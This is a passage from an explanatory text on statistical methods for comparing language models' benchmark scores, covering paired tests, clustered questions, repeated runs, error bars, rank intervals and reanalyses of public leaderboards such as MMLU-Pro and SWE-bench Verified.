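The single-model intervals overlap in all four pairs, yet the SVM is significantly better than Bi-LSTM even after correction. Gemini leads Grok by 11 descriptions, and Grok leads XLM-RoBERTa by the same number. The p-values differ because Gemini and Grok differed on only 23 descriptions, while Grok and XLM-RoBERTa differed on 67. If Gemini and Grok had classified separate sets of descriptions, the same scores would have given a p-value of about 0.28.

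A researcher who had planned only the comparison between Gemini and Grok could call the difference significant. But Ali and colleagues chose this pair to show the spread among five chatbots, in which Gemini scored highest and Grok lowest. Five chatbots form ten pairs, and this pair had the largest gap, so a correction for four tests may be too lenient. Even without a correction, the difference would not have been significant if Grok had correctly classified one of the 17 descriptions that only Gemini got right. The split would then have been 16 to 6, with a p-value of 0.052. The team collected only one answer per description from each chatbot, so we can't tell from the data how likely such a change is.

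Comparing p-values is no safer than comparing intervals, just as separate Friedman tests can't establish that the order of the models changed. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance of significantly beating an older model, and their results are independent, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will do so. *Statistics Done Wrong* illustrates this with two invented drugs and a placebo.

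*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a paper on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), reports that one small model shows a significant effect on one pool of items and a non-significant effect on another. To support its claim that the effect depends on the model, the paper compares two models directly on 36 shared items (p = 0.006).

### Paired bootstrap and sign-flip tests

McNemar's test works only for right-or-wrong scores. For partial credit or grades from 0 to 100, analysts can use a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions. To compare Fir and Hazel, the computer draws 1,000 questions at random with replacement from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' scores on each question together, calculates the gap between their average scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form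 a confidence interval, and the difference is significant if the interval excludes zero. Drawing the questions separately for each model would ignore the pairing and give a wider interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the standard error formula works well there. The bootstrap is more useful when the score is more complicated than an average or the questions come from a complicated sampling scheme.

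A sign-flip test applies the Friedman test's shuffling method to two models, assuming they are interchangeable on every question. Each repetition swaps the two models' scores on each question with 50% probability, then recalculates the average gap. A swap flips the sign of the difference on that question. With right-or-wrong scores, swapping only matters for discordant items, which exactly one model got right, so a sign-flip test that counts every possible pattern of swaps gives the same result as the exact version of McNemar's test.

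A bootstrap can also produce a p-value. The version in *evalci* shifts the differences so that their average is zero, then measures how often resampling produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. This test assumes only that the average gap is zero, while a permutation test assumes that the models are interchangeable. The two tests give similar results on large samples.

Both methods need enough repetitions for differences to remain significant after correction for many comparisons. With 999 random sign flips, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large to pass Holm's first threshold for the 105 pairs among fifteen models. In *evalci*'s comparison of nine models on MMLU, the five significant gaps between neighbours all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. This is 0.0001 multiplied by the 36 pairs among nine models, so the unadjusted p-values were probably the smallest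 that about 10,000 repetitions can produce.

### Clustered questions

The calculations so far treat the questions as independent. When questions come in related clusters, as on MGSM, this makes single-model intervals too narrow, so even intervals that do not overlap may not indicate a significant difference. The effect is larger on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 points before adjusting for the clusters and 1.34 after. Two intervals based on the unadjusted error would stop overlapping at a gap of about 1.7 points. If the models' scores were uncorrelated, the correct p-value for that gap would be about 0.36.

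To compare two models on clustered questions, Miller first takes the difference d on each question and subtracts the average difference. The analyst adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and uses

SE = (1/n) × √( sum of the squared cluster totals ).

If the differences within a cluster tend to have the same sign, their total is large and the standard error rises. Suppose Fir and Hazel's 1,000 questions come from 250 passages, with four questions each, and the differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. That correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. With 60 and 30 discordant items, the standard error rises from 0.94 to 1.19 points and the p-value from 0.0016 to 0.012. The result is still significant as a single comparison but no longer passes Holm's first threshold for ten pairs.

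Clustering affects the comparison between two models only when it occurs in the differences between their scores. A difficult passage that lowers both models' scores by the same amount widens each model's own interval but has no effect on the gap. Differences cluster when one model is better at certain kinds of passages. This seems to happen with subjects on MMLU-Pro, where Kotawala's correction for clustering raised the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs from four to six out of nine.

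A bootstrap has to resample whole clusters, as Rua and colleagues did with programming problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions on a topic, each worded six ways, to test models before and after fine-tuning, and resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings. A sign-flip test can similarly flip the signs of all the differences in a cluster together.

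### Repeated runs

Repeated answers to one question are also related, so the analyst should use their average as the question's score. Counting ten answers to each of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent answers would make the standard error too small.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise between runs but not the noise from sampling the questions. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 6.6.

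Wang measured the noise between runs and the noise from the draw of questions for many pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, the noise between runs was typically larger, so averaging over runs often helps a great deal. Wang also estimates how large the gap between two typical models with about 50% accuracy must be to reach significance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems.

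| Analysis | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging and pairing help more together than either alone, because each removes a different source of noise. Wang also compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In a paired analysis of single answers, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

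Some evaluators calculate error bars only from the spread between repeated runs on the same questions. These bars leave out the uncertainty from sampling the questions, so even when two models' bars don't overlap, the difference between the models may not hold on new questions. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for calculating its confidence intervals this way.

Setting the temperature to 0 can remove most of the variation between runs but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. In Miller's example of expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance and differences between runs contribute 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, a model answering true-or-false questions always gives its more likely answer, so the whole 1/4 comes from the questions and repeated runs can no longer reduce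 it.

Repeating runs also does not reveal errors that stay the same in every run. Many evaluations use a language model as a judge, and a different judge or prompt might have given different scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than those that account for such choices. Some of this error cancels when the same judge grades both models, as Kaplan argues for comparisons of one model before and after a change. It is less likely to cancel between models from different companies if the judge prefers one model's style.

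### The minimum detectable difference

Evaluators can rearrange Miller's sample-size formula to find how small a gap a benchmark is likely to detect. Estimates of the gap vary around the true value, and the result is significant if the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

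minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the gap.

For Fir and Hazel, the smallest true gap that the evaluator could detect with 80% probability is about 2.6 points with 60 and 30 discordant items, and about 4.6 points with 150 and 120. To detect a true gap of three points with the same probability, the evaluator would need about 780 questions in the first case and 2,350 in the second. A benchmark can therefore have enough questions to compare two models with similar strengths but too few to compare another pair that has the same accuracies but differs on more questions.

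Correcting for many comparisons raises the minimum. A Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs increases the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.26, which raises the two values to 3.9 and 6.7 points.

The standard error of the gap depends on the number of discordant items, which nobody knows before the models have answered. Evaluators can estimate that number from earlier models on the same benchmark. If they can see only published scores, they can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the gap is close to that of a single model's score. For Fir and Hazel this gives about 1.2 or 1.3 points, between the values for the two cases.

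An observed gap can be significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference. With 60 and 30 discordant items, the minimum is 2.6 points, but any observed gap above about 1.9 points would be significant. Gemma-7B's lead on HellaSwag was at the edge of significance, yet the benchmark had only about half the questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Kotawala uses this calculation to judge the size of a benchmark and says it doesn't overturn a p-value. The calculation is most informative when a result is not significant. The medical comparison of Gemini and Grok, with 23 discordant items, had a minimum detectable difference of about 2.4 points, so it could easily have missed a true difference of one point.

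### Error bars of one standard error and 84% intervals

Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that some AI companies' charts have no error bars, and that most of the error bars that do appear extend one standard error to either side. Such a bar is about a 68% confidence interval, roughly half as long as a 95% interval. If two of these bars just touch, the difference between the models has a p-value of about 0.16, assuming independent estimates with equal standard errors.

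Many charts don't make clear what their error bars represent. According to Arawjo, Scale AI's leaderboard labels its bars only as a range. Anthropic describes some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but doesn't give a confidence level. Taken literally, that phrase means the bars reflect variation between runs but not the variation that comes from sampling the questions. Arawjo found one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from the evaluation organization METR.

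Researchers can also deliberately use shorter intervals, so that checking for overlap works as a significance test. For two independent models with equal standard errors, intervals that extend 1.39 standard errors to either side, or about 83% intervals, do not overlap exactly when the difference is significant at the 5% level. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, tested this approach in simulations of skewed data, drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from the same population for each setting. In a typical setting, 84% intervals failed to overlap about 5% of the time, as a test at the 5% level should, while 95% intervals failed to overlap only 0.5% of the time.

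These intervals match a test only for independent samples. When two models answer the same questions, the right length depends on the correlation between their scores. Fir and Hazel would need confidence intervals of about 54% if their discordant items split 60 to 30, and about 80% if they split 150 to 120. Where Wang's rule of thumb holds, the right length is almost exactly one standard error to either side, so the bars that Arawjo criticizes would happen to match a paired test. Readers shouldn't rely on this coincidence, because one-standard-error bars for Fir and Hazel don't overlap in either case, but the difference is significant in only one.

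A single error bar per model cannot be right for every pair on a leaderboard. In Wang's example, two models answer almost identically and a third answers very differently. The gap between the first two has a much smaller standard error than the gap between either of them and the third, so the first two would need short bars when compared with each other and long bars when compared with the third. Miller recommends publishing a separate table with the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. If the evaluators also release the question-level results, readers can test any pair missing from the table.

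## Simulations: how the methods perform when the truth is known

The true order of the models on a real leaderboard is unknown, so nobody can check whether a significant difference is real. In a simulation, the analyst sets the true scores, generates thousands of artificial result tables from them and applies the method to each. If two models have equal true scores, every significant difference between them is a false finding, and a test at the 5% level should produce one in about 5% of the tables. If their true scores differ, every non-significant result is a miss. For intervals, the analyst measures coverage, the share of tables in which the interval contains the true value. Benavoli and colleagues used a simulation of this kind to compare the sign test with average ranks.

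These counts are also uncertain. With 1,000 tables, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so an observed rate of 6% is no reason to distrust a test. More seriously, the results hold only for data like those simulated. A test that performs well on independent questions may fail on MGSM, where each problem appears in ten languages.

### Tests over tasks

Demšar decided against simulating tests over tasks for two reasons. First, the analyst would have to assume how scores are distributed across real tasks, which is what is in dispute. Anyone can make a t-test fail by generating non-normal data. Second, the tests measure different things. If a model wins nine tasks narrowly and loses the tenth badly, it is better by the sign test's standard but may be worse by the t-test's, so there is no single correct answer to score the tests against.

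Demšar instead resampled real results from seven learning algorithms on 40 data sets. Each experiment drew ten data sets at random and recorded which tests were significant, and Demšar repeated this 1,000 times. To vary the size of the differences, some draws favoured one algorithm. The chance of drawing a data set was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−kd)),

where d is the algorithm's lead on that data set and k sets the strength of the bias. At k = 15, a data set on which the algorithm leads by ten percentage points is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one on which it trails by ten. The table shows how often three tests were significant at that setting.

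| Test | Average over all 21 pairs | C4.5, C4.5 with m tuned | Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 36% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| Wilcoxon | 63% | 52.1% | 10.2% |
| Sign test | 31% | 15.7% | 0.1% |

The Wilcoxon test gave significant results more often than the t-test for all 21 pairs. The t-test should have the advantage on normally distributed data, so Demšar concludes that real results violate the t-test's assumptions. That seems plausible, but the experiment had no way to check which significant results were correct, so some of the Wilcoxon test's extra findings could be false.

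The same experiments show how much a test's result depends on the choice of data sets. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference between C4.5 and its tuned version in 52.1% of draws. Two research teams who each drew ten data sets would therefore agree only half the time on whether the difference was significant (0.521² + 0.479² = 0.50). Demšar recommends using as many data sets as possible, especially when comparing more than two algorithms.

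In comparisons of all seven algorithms, the Friedman test was significant more often than ANOVA when the algorithms were similar, and about equally often when they differed greatly. The Nemenyi test also found more differences than Tukey's test, its parametric counterpart.

*Advanced nonparametric tests for multiple comparisons in the design of experiments* (García, Fernández and colleagues, 2010) used a similar design, with eight algorithms and 48 data sets, to compare the Friedman test with two alternatives. Quade's test gives more weight to data sets with widely spread scores. The aligned ranks test subtracts each data set's average from its scores and then ranks all the results together, so large leads count for more than small ones.

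No test was consistently the most powerful. With eight algorithms and ten data sets, Quade's test gave the strongest evidence and the aligned ranks test the weakest. With four algorithms and six data sets, the Friedman test was the most conservative. García and colleagues suggest considering the alternatives to the Friedman test when there are no more than four or five algorithms.

A worked example in the same paper shows how this choice can affect the results. It compares the leading algorithm, PDFC, with three others on 24 data sets. The p-values for the comparison with NNEP, one of the two algorithms tied for second place, are as follows.

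| Test used for the ranks | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| Aligned ranks | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Quade | 0.028 | 0.043 |

Only Quade's test gives a significant difference after correction. A researcher who tried all three tests and reported the most favourable result would have a false finding more than 5% of the time.

Quade's test was also the most sensitive to the choice of data sets. In random draws with eight algorithms, it was far more powerful than the Friedman test on 20 data sets but the least powerful of the three on 40. García and colleagues warn that adding a few data sets on which a new method does very well could exaggerate differences, and they recommend the test only when researchers can justify how it weights the data sets.

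They then compared eight post-hoc corrections for testing one algorithm against all the others. Bonferroni's was clearly the weakest. Holm's and four relatives had similar power, and Finner's, which is also simple to calculate, found noticeably more differences. Li's was often the most powerful, but its threshold depends on the largest p-value. The other comparisons need a p-value below 0.047 if the largest is 0.10, but below 0.005 if it is 0.90. Li's correction therefore did even worse than Bonferroni's in a comparison of two very similar algorithms. Holm's correction is safer for a leaderboard with several near-equal models at the top. This study, like Demšar's, could not count false findings, so it can't show whether the more powerful corrections kept the error rate at 5%.

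### Tests and intervals over questions

The objection to artificial data is weaker for right-or-wrong questions, because two accuracies and a correlation are enough to describe a pair of models. Kotawala simulated pairs of models answering 500 questions, with accuracies of 50%, 70% or 90% and varying correlation. Each of five settings had 1,500 trials with equally accurate models and 1,500 with a true gap that should give 80% power. The table shows the results for five paired tests.

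| Test | Largest deviation from a 5% error rate (points) | Median power | Largest deviation from 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, chi-squared | 0.9 | 79% | 5.3 |
| McNemar, exact | 1.1 | 76% | 10.2 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.8 | 79% | 5.9 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 1.1 | 76% | 10.6 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 | 79% | 5.2 |

The error rates have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could explain most of the deviations from 5%. The differences in power are more informative. The exact test is conservative because discordant items come in whole numbers. With 20 discordant items, a split of 15 to 5 gives a p-value of 0.041 and a split of 14 to 6 gives 0.115, so the test's real error rate is 4.1% rather than 5%. The mid-p version is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split.

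Kotawala also checked the sample-size formula on real answers, treating the gap between two models on the full benchmark as the truth. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give 80% power, drew that many at random from the benchmark 1,000 times, and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test was significant in 79.6% to 82.7% of draws.

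Five hundred questions are enough for the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, but many specialized benchmarks have far fewer, and on these the interval can be much too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this argument in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval.

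For independent right-or-wrong questions, the coverage can be calculated exactly instead of simulated. The table assumes a model whose true accuracy is 95%.

| Questions | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 88% | 97% |
| 300 | 93% | 95% |

The usual interval fails mainly because it estimates the standard error from the observed score. A model with 95% accuracy answers all 30 questions correctly about 21% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval is the single point 100%. The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error separately for each possible accuracy and includes every accuracy within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. For a perfect score on 30 questions, it runs from 89% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand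 gives almost the same range.

The number of questions needed depends on the score. At a true accuracy of 50%, the usual interval covers the true value about 96% of the time, even with 30 questions. Coverage is worst near 0% and 100%, which affects strong models on easy benchmarks and weak models on very hard ones.

### Rank intervals when models are tied

Neuhof and Benjamini tested two kinds of rank interval on simulated tasks with 10 or 30 models. The first uses pairwise tests with Holm's correction. The second uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the scores and ranks the models. A 95% bootstrap interval keeps the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In some simulations, several models had the same true score. Such models share a range of true ranks, and an interval counts as correct only if it contains the whole range.

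| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98.4% |

These figures average over intervals at the 90%, 95% and 98% levels. For 95% intervals alone, with ties and uncorrelated models, the bootstrap's coverage was 71% to 77% with 10 models and 57% or 58% with 30. With 30 models, coverage was about the same whether each model had 10 scores or 200.

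The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed scores as the true ones. Suppose 30 models are equally good, so each could hold any rank from 1 to 30. One scores highest by chance. The resamples start from that lucky score, so the model comes last in very few of them, and its interval leaves out the lower ranks. Even if all 30 observed scores were identical, each model would come first in only about one resample in 30, or 3.3%. An interval that cuts off 2.5% at each end would barely include first place. With more than 40 equal models, most intervals would have to exclude first place.

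Adding questions doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the chance gaps between the scores and the spread of the resamples in the same proportion. Pairwise tests avoid the problem because they rule out a rank only when there is significant evidence against it.

Exact ties are probably rare among real models, but a gap much smaller than the noise has almost the same effect. If the top ten models on a leaderboard are within a fraction of a point of each other, the one that is truly best could easily rank eighth, and a bootstrap interval for its rank might then exclude first place.

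When the models really do differ, the safer intervals from pairwise tests are wider than the bootstrap intervals. In one setting without ties, with 30 models and 10 scores each, the 95% bootstrap intervals spanned about 4 places on average and covered the true rank 96% of the time. The pairwise intervals spanned about 11 places and almost always covered it. With 200 scores each, the bootstrap intervals spanned about 1 place and the pairwise intervals about 2.

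### The reported winner

Benchmark announcements usually focus on the model in first place, which is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average 81.9%, and its 95% interval will miss that model's true accuracy about 22% of the time, because any of the ten models could have scored too high. Models that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

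An evaluator can use a method called Multiple Comparisons with the Best to report a set of possible winners instead of one. The evaluator drops a model if any other model leads it by more than a set margin. The set is wrong only if it leaves out the truly best model, which can happen only if one of the other k − 1 models appears to beat it by more than the margin. The evaluator therefore needs to correct for only k − 1 one-sided comparisons, which is a milder correction than the one for all pairs.

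In the invented benchmark, with a standard error of 1.5 points for each gap, a Bonferroni correction for three one-sided tests gives a margin of 2.13 × 1.5, or 3.2 points. Ash trails Birch by 2.7 points and stays in the set. Cedar trails by 3.7 points and drops out, as does Elm. The rank intervals that covered all four models at once still included first place for Cedar, because they allowed for errors anywhere in the order. The standard version of the method also accounts for correlation between the comparisons, which makes the margin slightly smaller.

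Some models in such a set may be clearly worse than others in it, because the method tests only whether each model could be first. A larger benchmark might eliminate them. The set is still useful for choosing a model, because price or speed can decide between the candidates.

### Rank intervals for repeated looks

All the intervals so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of questions in advance and calculates the intervals once. Evaluators often watch results as they arrive and stop when the order seems clear. Each look is another chance for a false finding. For one pair of equal models tested at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false finding to about 19%.

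In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times to measure how repeated checks affect rank intervals. Ordinary rank intervals with an intended error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Their alternative keeps the chance of any false statement below 5% however often the evaluator checks and whenever the evaluation stops.

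The method measures evidence by the winnings of imaginary gamblers. To test whether Fir is better than Hazel, five gamblers start with one unit each and repeatedly bet on Fir, each staking a different fixed share of their capital (3%, 6%, 12%, 25% or 50%). The gambler who stakes 25% gains a quarter of their capital on each question that only Fir gets right and loses a quarter on each that only Hazel gets right. If Fir is no better than Hazel, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gamblers' average capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. This limit covers the whole sequence of questions, so checking the results repeatedly does not raise the chance above 1 in 20.

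With 60 discordant items in Fir's favour and 30 in Hazel's, the average capital ends at about 35.5 units. Its reciprocal, 0.028, can be used as a one-sided p-value. The ordinary one-sided McNemar p-value is 0.0008, so the freedom to stop at any time makes the p-value much larger in this example.

To rank many models, the method lists every possible order, including ties, and eliminates an order once the average capital on all the comparisons it contradicts reaches 20. A model's possible ranks are those it holds in the remaining orders. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut or a different algorithm. A tie between Fir and Hazel contradicts both "Fir is better" and "Hazel is better". The average capital on those two bets is about 17.8 at the end, so a tie would remain possible unless the average had reached 20 earlier.

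The loss of power can be smaller on a fixed benchmark whose questions come in random order, because the method accounts for how few questions remain. At a planned look halfway through, Khosravi and Huo's method established about as many differences as the strongest ordinary procedure. For single pairs on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test valid at every look required about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test. The test valid at every look did not establish a difference between one pair of neighbouring models whose ordinary p-value was 0.00006.

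The guarantee also lets evaluators save money by dropping a model once its place is settled, for example when it can no longer be in the top three. The guarantee holds only if the questions do not depend on earlier results, every remaining model answers each question, and the set of models is fixed in advance. The intervals therefore remain valid when a leaderboard adds questions, but not when it adds models, as most public leaderboards do.

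## Reanalyses of public leaderboards and surveys of published papers

Researchers can apply these tests to existing leaderboards without running any models if the evaluators published their results. Kotawala did this for two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and counted how many of the displayed gaps were big enough to detect reliably with benchmarks of that size.

### The resolution ratio

For each pair of models, Kotawala calculates N*, the number of shared questions that would give an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gap equalled the observed one. The resolution ratio is

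q = N / N*,

where N is the number of questions the benchmark actually has. The benchmark resolves the gap if q is at least 1.

For a single pair, q contains the same information as the p-value. If T is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then q = (T/2.80)², so a resolved gap is at least 2.80 standard errors wide and has a p-value of at most about 0.005. A gap of between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors is significant but unresolved, as with Gemma-7B's narrow lead on HellaSwag, where q is 0.50.

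A low q means the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The gap may still be significant, and the displayed order may still be correct.

N* is uncertain because it depends on the observed gap. On the first leaderboard, all seven pairs with gaps of two points or less were unresolved. When Kotawala resampled the questions, only four of those pairs stayed unresolved in at least 95% of the resamples.

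### Forty pairs on four benchmarks

The first leaderboard provided results for five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Kotawala compared all ten pairs on each of four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved.

| Observed gap (points) | Pairs | Unresolved | Median N* as a multiple of the benchmark's size |
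|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Over 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The closest pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B on Winogrande. They differed by one correct answer out of 1,267, and N* was about 2.4 million.

The gap needed for significance depends on the benchmark and the pair of models, so five points is not a general threshold. *Eval-Arena*, a website that compares thousands of pairs of older models, lists the smallest significant gap and the largest non-significant gap on each benchmark. These are 4.9 and 9.8 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and 1.5 and 2.6 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. A three-point lead would therefore have been significant for every pair on GSM8K and for none on HumanEval.

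### Neighbours on MMLU-Pro

On the second leaderboard, Kotawala compared neighbours among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved, and three of those four gaps were also not significant. The fourth gap, ultiima-72B's lead of 0.9 points over Qwen2.5-72B, was significant (p = 0.007), but its N* was 13,086, about a thousand more questions than the benchmark has.

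Detecting similar gaps can require very different numbers of questions. Calme-3.1-78b leads its close relative CalmeRys-78B by 1.7 points, and 778 questions would be enough because the two have only 360 discordant items. Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, but they have 3,134 discordant items, so N* is 5,787.

These numbers treat the questions as independent. Kotawala also grouped the questions by MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which raised the number of unresolved pairs to six. The largest change was for calme-2.4-rys-78b's 6.6-point lead over Reflection-70B, where N* rose from 433 to 13,621 because the lead came mainly from particular subjects. That lead is unresolved but would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.009. Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz would no longer be significant, with a p-value of about 0.12.

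The number of unresolved pairs depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved pairs, and grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine. The count of nine seems less relevant, since a new version of the benchmark would presumably include easy and hard questions again. Grouping by subject suits a claim about new subjects, but a reader interested only in these 14 subjects can use the original count of four.

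Kotawala also repeated the analysis with corrections for multiple comparisons and for repeated looks at the results.

| Analysis | Unresolved, first leaderboard (40 pairs) | Unresolved, MMLU-Pro (9 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 | 4 |
| Bonferroni correction | 14 | 4 |
| Test valid at every look | 14 | 5 |
| Questions grouped by subject | not tested | 6 |

The Bonferroni count for MMLU-Pro corrects for only the nine neighbouring pairs. Correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models would leave a fifth pair unresolved, because resolving Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz would then require about 12,400 questions.

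An appendix describes a small test of newer models from May 2026. Kotawala gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick 3,000 random MMLU-Pro questions and kept the 1,350 on which no model returned an error. Of the three neighbouring pairs, only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.8 points apart, were unresolved. Kotawala calls the panel closed-source, but the weights of those two models are public. The test is weak evidence about current leaderboards because it has only three neighbouring pairs and excludes more than half of the questions.

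### Nine MMLU scores from 2024

Often only the overall scores are public. Shreyas Chandrahas, who developed the *evalci* library, tested nine MMLU scores from the 2024 paper that introduced Llama 3. The models ranged from Llama 3 8B, with 69.4%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 89.9%. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.
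- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 point.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.

A paired test requires data on which questions each model got right, and those data were not public. Chandrahas instead built a list of 14,042 right and wrong answers for each model that matched its score, and compared the lists as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Because models' answers are usually correlated, a paired test would probably have found more differences, so Chandrahas describes three as an upper limit.

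The true number could well be zero, because even a correlation of about 0.1 between the models' answers would have made all three gaps significant after correction. In Kotawala's comparisons of neighbours on MMLU-Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. The published accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the three gaps, so each would be significant on its own. But allowing for differences between subjects could raise the number, so three is only a likely upper limit.

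### SWE-bench and other recent benchmarks

Apart from the small panel, these reanalyses use models from around 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken. Three reanalyses from late 2026 cover SWE-bench Verified, whose leading entries use models from late 2025. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls its steps. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks.

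Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. They describe this as a far more extreme failure than Kotawala's 11 of 40 and 4 of 9, but part of the contrast comes from how crowded the leaderboard is. The thirty entries span only 8.8 points, so neighbours are on average about 0.3 points apart, or one and a half tasks. Adding more entries of similar strength would make neighbours even harder to separate without any change to the benchmark.

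On a larger SWE-bench collection of 2,294 tasks, where 24 entries span 52 points, 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Comparing all 435 pairs among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified also gives a less extreme result, with 194 pairs differing significantly before correction and 41 after Holm's correction.

Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of separation to entries succeeding on the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that can separate them. But for a gap of a given size, the paired test is more powerful when two entries disagree on fewer tasks. The entries are hard to separate mainly because the gaps between them are so small.

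Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used a bootstrap to estimate rank intervals for 173 entries. Each resample drew 268 tasks instead of 500. This made the noise in the resamples larger than the chance gaps in the original scores, which reduces the ordinary bootstrap's problem with tied models. They then grouped entries whose rank intervals shared at least one rank. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined, the leading group had more than one model.

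The size of the leading group on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on the rule.

| Reanalysis | Rule | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No significant difference from the leader, uncorrected | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 80% rank intervals share a rank | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues | No significant difference from the leader, after Holm's correction | 19 |
| Xu and colleagues | 95% rank intervals share a rank | 24 |

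Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined the 45 pairs in the top ten, giving each software project equal weight and requiring a lead of at least two points. Only five leads met the conditions, and none did after an adjustment for all 45 comparisons. Huang labels 39 pairs "underpowered", meaning that the interval for the gap includes zero or the gap is under two points. This differs from a low resolution ratio, since some of these pairs might keep the label however many tasks the benchmark had.

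All three teams used the same public results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It also can't show that the underlying models are equally good, because scores also depend on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 tasks with one scaffold and 317 with another, a difference of almost 30 percentage points.

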